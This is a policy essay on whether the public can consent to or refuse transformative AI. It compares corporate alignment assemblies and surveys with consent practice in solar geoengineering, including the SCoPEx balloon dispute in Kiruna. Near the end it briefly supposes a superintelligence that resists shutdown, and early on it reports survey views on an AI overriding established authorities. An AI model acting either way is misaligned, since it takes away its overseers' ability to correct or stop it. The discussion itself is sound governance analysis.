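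The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six dialogues in 2025, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. It found that 58 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Evidently, many people who think AI could make better decisions do not think this gives it the right to make them.

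The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations, but it doesn't name any system that a company delayed or withheld because of them. For 2026, the project planned to survey the same people repeatedly and publish an annual index of global trust in AI. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate forum for governments and other stakeholders that first met in Geneva in July 2026 (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

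### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It limited the experiments to questions about model behaviour, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice, because it could change that behaviour and compare the results. OpenAI said the experiments were not meant to bind anyone, "at least for now", and would complement government regulation without replacing it.

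Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One winner, Democratic Fine-Tuning, built a chatbot that presented people with scenarios and produced "value cards" for them to review. Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to spread over several statements, so they could show how strongly they felt about each. The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that would win support across political divides. All the guidelines its American participants produced, including some on vaccine information, had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike.

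Several of the lessons that OpenAI drew in January 2024 suggest that consent would be hard to obtain this way. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A company can ask people again about how a chatbot should discuss vaccines, but asking again is no use once they have approved something irreversible. Some teams found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most teams had trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people thought that an AI assistant's answers should never be restricted, and majority voting overruled them.

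OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, a study of public views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate public agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

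The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned them into proposed changes, partly with AI, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. Participants had judged sample answers and did not review the Spec itself, and nobody checked the final proposals with them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a lot to expect from a survey of this kind.

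### Advice and permission

In the exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic, the organisers and sponsors chose the questions, which took for granted that the companies would go on building AI. Participants were asked how this should be done but not whether they consented to it, much as a hospital might ask patients how they would like the ward to be run without asking whether they agree to surgery.

In the 2023 assembly on risk, one participant tried to refuse by submitting a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The moderators removed it because they could not act on it. This was reasonable given that they wanted to find risks that researchers could design tests for, but it meant that nobody voted on the statement, so there is no record of how many participants agreed with it. The voting method would have made a refusal hard to detect anyway, since someone who picks one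 of two safeguards may still think that no safeguard is good enough.

The sponsors had not agreed to be bound by the answers either. OpenAI promised to listen and reply, but its own reviewers made the final decisions on the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo, says the company's method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". The claim about transparency is fair, since Anthropic published the public's constitution and the data behind it. The claim about accountability is harder to defend. Under the standard that Morrow and colleagues apply to geoengineering, outsiders must be able to penalise an institution that fails them, and the 1,002 participants could not have penalised Anthropic for ignoring them.

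If a company did promise to obey, a thousand people would be deciding for everyone else. A good sample shows what the population would probably say if everyone had deliberated, which makes it evidence of hypothetical consent. It therefore has the weakness Wong found in that model, because people outside the sample still haven't agreed to anything. Some of their views may not even be represented. A view held by one person in a thousand is shared by about 8 million people worldwide, but a random sample of 1,200 has a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. Leaving them out matters a great deal if each person is entitled to refuse, even though it hardly affects a company's picture of what most people think. Anthropic's screening also excluded people who had paid no attention to generative AI, though they run the same risks as everyone else.

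A jury is a small group that can decide for other people because the law gives it that authority. Twelve people would have no right to convict anyone merely because they resembled the community.

The organisers accept much of this. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public, and they warn that their method could distract from public input into governance decisions or be mistaken for a way of making those decisions. They argue that developers should not decide alone how models behave, and that public input can make the models better. The results on bias give this some support. But the Collective Intelligence Project now goes further and wants democratic input to become a standard part of how advanced AI systems are "evaluated and authorized". If it succeeds, it will no longer be able to answer critics by saying that it only sought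 advice.

Critics call it participation washing when an institution consults people to lend legitimacy to a decision it has already made. OpenAI listed this among the ways a democratic process can fail. It can happen without bad faith. Two of the grant teams found that after a session, participants were more likely to think the public could help guide AI behaviour. They may be right about the public's abilities, but the sessions gave the public no power over OpenAI, and people could easily confuse ability with power. A company that says plainly that the results don't bind it has not deceived its participants, but it would deceive other people if it later cited the exercise as proof that the public had agreed to its plans.

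### What a power to refuse would require

Like a legislature, an assembly with a real power of refusal would need the companies' test results, a law to enforce a "no" and a new vote before each irreversible step. It would have to meet before the companies began the work, and its members would have to be free to answer that nobody should build the system. Someone independent of the developers would need to write the question and choose the experts, and the members would need time to question both the developers and their critics. The rules would also have to state in advance what happens if the assembly cannot agree, which under a consent standard would mean that the work does not go ahead.

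Finding a sponsor with the authority to carry out a global assembly's decision is probably a much bigger obstacle than money. The Collective Intelligence Project puts the cost of such an assembly at more than $10 million, which is little for the largest AI companies. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs had some of that authority when it held a national alignment assembly on information integrity in March 2024 and used the method to shape policy. A government can turn an assembly's advice into law, and voters can remove a government that ignores it, but Taiwan's government cannot stop a company in California from training a model.

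Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023) proposed an assembly closer to the scale of the problem. It invited AI companies and all states to meet in a neutral country and set up intergovernmental organisations for AI. The campaigners said they were taking Sam Altman at his word, because he had called for a global assembly like the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. That convention's draft had no force until nine states had ratified it, and most of the people it then governed, including women and enslaved people, had no vote. A global assembly's decisions on AI would also need ratification, but a country that refused to ratify the approval of transformative AI would still be exposed to the risk.

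## What does geoengineering governance show about asking permission?

Nobody has given a public body the power to refuse transformative AI, but some scientists who study solar geoengineering have tried to let a public body refuse their own experiments. Their attempts go back to 2009, when a group of academics sent a British House of Commons committee five rules, later known as the Oxford Principles, for research and any later deployment.

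### Consent as an ideal

Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013), in *The Oxford Principles*, set out the rules and explain the thinking behind them:

1. Regulators should treat geoengineering as a public good. Private firms may take part, but there is a presumption against giving them exclusive control.
2. The public should take part in decisions.
3. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish all their results, including negative ones.
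4. A body independent of the researchers should assess the impacts.
5. Robust governance should be in place before anyone decides about deployment.

Under the rule on participation, researchers should, "wherever possible", notify and consult the people their work affects and ideally obtain their "prior informed consent". Who those people are depends on the technique. Capturing carbon dioxide by machine and burying it within one country will probably need agreement only in that country, but putting aerosols into the stratosphere "will likely require global agreement".

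The words "wherever possible" and "ideally" make consent something to aim for, and Rayner and colleagues deliberately leave its form open. They expect societies to differ over which of the three models Wong examines (explicit, implied or hypothetical consent) is good enough. They decline to say in advance whether any group may veto a field test. They also leave unsettled whether people count as affected only when research has material effects on them, or also when it challenges their moral and cultural beliefs.

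"The Oxford Principles" defends the vagueness of its rules for geoengineering by comparing them to the Belmont Principles, the broad ethical principles that American review boards interpret when they judge medical research. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a patient who refuses to join a trial normally stays out of it, no matter how the board interprets the Belmont Principles. The Oxford Principles don't say what happens after a refusal.

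Rayner and colleagues propose a more definite procedure based on stage gates, reviews that researchers must pass before each new step, from computer models through laboratory work and outdoor experiments to any deployment. At each gate the researchers explain in writing how they will satisfy all five principles, and an outside reviewer must have the authority to withhold approval. A university ethics committee might be enough for a computer model. If an experiment could affect several countries, the reviewers should include representatives from all of them.

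Researchers on a British project called SPICE wanted to test a balloon and hose by releasing a small amount of water. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, explain that the public research councils would fund the outdoor test only after advice from an independent panel, which applied five criteria covering matters such as safety and public engagement. The review delayed the test so that the team could consult more people. The lead scientist later cancelled it. People still debate why, but one reason was a patent involving a member of the team.

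### The balloon over Kiruna

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a much harder test of asking permission. Professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch started it to measure how aerosol plumes behave in the stratosphere, according to the university's own statement (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*). They planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, from a balloon and compare the results with computer simulations (SRM360, *Outdoor Experiments*). In 2019 Harvard set up an outside advisory committee to recommend whether the experiment should proceed, and on what conditions.

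The research team, the Keutsch Group, first wanted to test the balloon's equipment over Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, in June 2021. The group said that this flight would carry neither particles nor any device for releasing them, and that it was fairly standard, since more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019. It also promised not to fly without a formal recommendation from the committee. But the researchers and the committee had planned to invite the public's views only once the particle tests began, according to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*.

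Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. Nobody had consulted them about the flight. *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), a study of the dispute, reports that the Saami Council heard about it from groups that campaign against geoengineering. In an open letter dated 24 February 2021, the Council argued that "this technology and SCoPEx cannot be treated like other research", and that such research should wait for full global consensus on its acceptability. Frumkin and Peng, in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*, quote the letter as saying there were "no acceptable reasons" for allowing SCoPEx "either in Sweden or elsewhere".

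On 31 March the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation said it would not launch the balloon that summer. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the company had talked to experts, stakeholders and Harvard, and described scientists as divided over geoengineering. Harvard's committee had advised suspending test flights until it could consult people in Sweden, including Indigenous people, and the research team said it fully supported that advice.

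The Saami Council helped to stop the flight even though nobody had given it a veto. In the legal analysis *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, Cooper points out that the United Nations recognises a right of Indigenous peoples to free, prior and informed consent, but that governments have no universal standard for applying it. Some treat it as a duty to share information. In Norway, the Storheia wind farm went ahead despite objections about its effects on reindeer herding. The Saami Council did better in Kiruna because the company and the university were willing to listen.

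The reason the whole project ended three years later is less clear. According to Shaw and Stock, the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. In March 2024, Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. He said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. Keith, who had left for the University of Chicago, told Frumkin and Peng that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go ahead. Jinnah, who co-chaired the advisory committee, and Dove mention both public engagement and several technical problems.

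One author who compared protests against several technologies estimated that protest had 30 to 60 per cent influence on the cancellation. This is a personal judgement based on a few hours of research per case, but a partial influence fits what the researchers themselves have said. The project lost its launch site because of the 2021 objection, and probably much of its momentum. The objection did not lead to a final ruling against the experiment, and some committee members still wanted more public engagement before recommending that it go ahead, according to UC Santa Cruz.

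In its final report, the committee laid out a framework for reviewing an experiment's safety, scientific merit, finances, legality and engagement with society. It advised researchers to start that engagement as early as possible and not to assume they knew what would worry communities. It also concluded that governing one experiment at a time was "extremely challenging" and a poor substitute for a standard or central system.

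### Refusing a harmless step

SilverLining, an organisation that funds research on cooling the climate, had told the committee that reviewers should check SCoPEx for direct physical harm and scientific quality. It said they should not delay the project over wider social questions or let "the opinions of non-scientists" influence them. On this view, people in Kiruna had almost nothing to consent to, because the equipment test was about as dangerous as any other balloon flight.

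The Saami Council objected to where the test might lead. *Dimming the midnight sun* explains that Indigenous peoples have often found that "consultation" means being told what others have already decided, and that a project is very hard to stop once enough money has been spent on it. Refusing early is therefore sensible, even if the first step is harmless. But the Council's condition of full global consensus comes close to the unanimity rule, and would also block research that might show geoengineering to be too dangerous to use.

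Researchers who ask permission first can get it. Australian researchers who tested cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef got the consent of the local Manduburra organisation, which sent an observer. In Canada, one of two Haida councils approved an experiment that dumped iron into the ocean off Haida Gwaii, but many Haida people rejected the project and said the council had not spoken for the majority. With proxy consent, a small community's council, like a national legislature, can approve something that many of the people it represents reject.

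Some people start geoengineering projects without asking permission. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico, while SCoPEx, which had a committee and published its plans, never released any material. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban, and the company stopped its work there. In Alameda, California, researchers kept the details of a 2024 cloud-brightening test quiet to avoid controversy, and the city council voted to end it after residents and campaigners complained. In both places a public authority could step in afterwards, but no authority can do so for the whole planet. A 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention, which campaigners call a moratorium, only "invites" governments to refrain from geoengineering that may affect biodiversity.

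### A British public dialogue

The Natural Environment Research Council, Britain's main public funder of environmental science, has since asked members of the public what they think of such research. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) describes how 52 people spent more than 17 hours in four workshops and an online forum in the autumn of 2025. They heard from 19 specialists and received £325 each. The organisers chose the participants by lottery to broadly reflect the British population, but drew them from a pool of people who had volunteered for earlier exercises of this kind.

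Most participants had never heard of solar geoengineering, and some thought it sounded like science fiction. By the end, many strongly supported research, especially computer modelling, if it followed ethical principles. They were divided about outdoor experiments and much warier of large-scale tests and deployment, although only a few ruled deployment out completely and many could imagine it as a last resort. They drew up six principles, including doing no harm, not distracting from emissions cuts, and international oversight, but they disagreed about whether to bar private companies from research.

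Unlike participants in the alignment assemblies, these participants could discuss whether anyone should ever use the technology. They also approved one step without approving the next, which is what stage gates require. Learning more made some people keener on research and others more worried about the risks of deployment.

The dialogue is weaker as evidence of consent. The research council had already committed £10.5 million to four modelling projects, and another government agency was funding a £56.8 million programme that allowed small outdoor experiments. The report describes opinions with words such as "some" and "a few" and gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how many participants would have refused. A favourable answer also may not be enough for an experiment to go ahead. Participants in an earlier British dialogue gave conditional support to the SPICE trial, which never took place.

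### Can anyone lose the right to refuse?

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal when the people refusing are the main contributors to the emissions that caused the crisis. The argument has some force because a patient who refuses treatment mostly bears the consequences, while a heavily polluting country that blocks a remedy leaves others to suffer harm it helped cause.

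This clean-up could harm people who never polluted anything. Overriding a large emitter's refusal doesn't mean anyone else has consented, and many of the strongest objections come from people outside the large emitters. Jinnah and Dove report that the African Group warned the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 of "severe and maybe even existential risks to Africa and to the world". The philosopher Kyle Whyte has argued that rapid changes to their landscapes could force Indigenous communities to endure great hardship or migrate (Turtle Talk's *Kyle Whyte on Indigenous Peoples and Solar Radiation Management*). The argument gives no reason to override either group. Even in a high-emitting country, it is unclear why a child should lose the right to object because of older people's emissions.

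If the same principle applied to AI, it would weaken developers' standing to refuse regulation, because they are the main contributors to the risk. It would not justify imposing the risk on people who had no part in creating it.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Geoengineering interests people who want to restrain AI because countries have held back from a technology that looks cheap and useful. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates the annual direct cost of stratospheric aerosols at $1–10 billion and the annual global benefits at roughly $1–10 trillion by mid-century. Heninger also thinks the risks are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, which many opponents would dispute. He argues that large countries won't deploy a technology that nobody has tested properly, and that the tests don't happen because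 most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, funders tend to follow their advice, and small groups of campaigners block the few experiments that remain. He concludes that preventing research can prevent deployment.

Private profit makes this much harder to repeat with AI. Geoengineering research depends largely on governments, universities and donors, and Heninger estimates that even oil companies would gain little by paying for deployment. AI developers have customers and investors, so they could keep working even if most scientists opposed them.

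The number of actors also matters. Weitzman's free-driver problem arises because one country could cool the whole planet by itself. No country has tried, which is evidence against the view that someone will always build whatever can be built. The expense of frontier AI limits the number of developers for now, but Heninger notes that computer prices are falling faster than aircraft prices, so more developers could need to agree in the future. AI developers are also already racing each other, while there is no comparable race to cool the planet.

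Stage gates work best where a small experiment is clearly different from deployment. Releasing two kilograms of calcium carbonate cannot change the climate, although Rayner and colleagues admit that a test big enough to show whether geoengineering works might amount to deployment. An AI company's experiment can produce the finished system, which the company can soon sell or a thief can copy. If Yampolskiy is right that a sufficiently capable system is dangerous even during testing, the most important gate has to come before training, when reviewers can only guess what the system will be able to do.

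A mistake with geoengineering would be easiest to reverse early on, because most reflective particles soon fall out of the atmosphere. After years of heavy use, stopping suddenly could cause very rapid warming, known as termination shock. Hospitals and governments could come to depend on AI in a similar way. A superintelligence that resisted shutdown would be an even harder mistake to reverse.

Opponents of SCoPEx also had a specific launch site to oppose. The team had chosen Sweden partly because no American operator could offer a suitable launch that summer, so losing Kiruna meant a long delay. Data centres give opponents of AI similar targets, but a developer can often train its model elsewhere. A physical site also gives people who live nearby more influence than others who might be affected. The Saami Council could object to a balloon overhead, but a farmer in another country whose rainfall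 might change after deployment had no local launch to protest against.

The last difference is that no country is yet using aerosols to cool the planet, so refusing permission avoids that risk, even though the climate keeps warming. AI companies are already training and selling increasingly capable systems, so their opponents have to stop work that is under way. Reviewers could still block the next step if they controlled something the developers needed. The research councils had that power over SPICE because they controlled its funding. For AI, reviewers would need to control something like licences or access to computing power, and a government would first have to make their approval a legal requirement.
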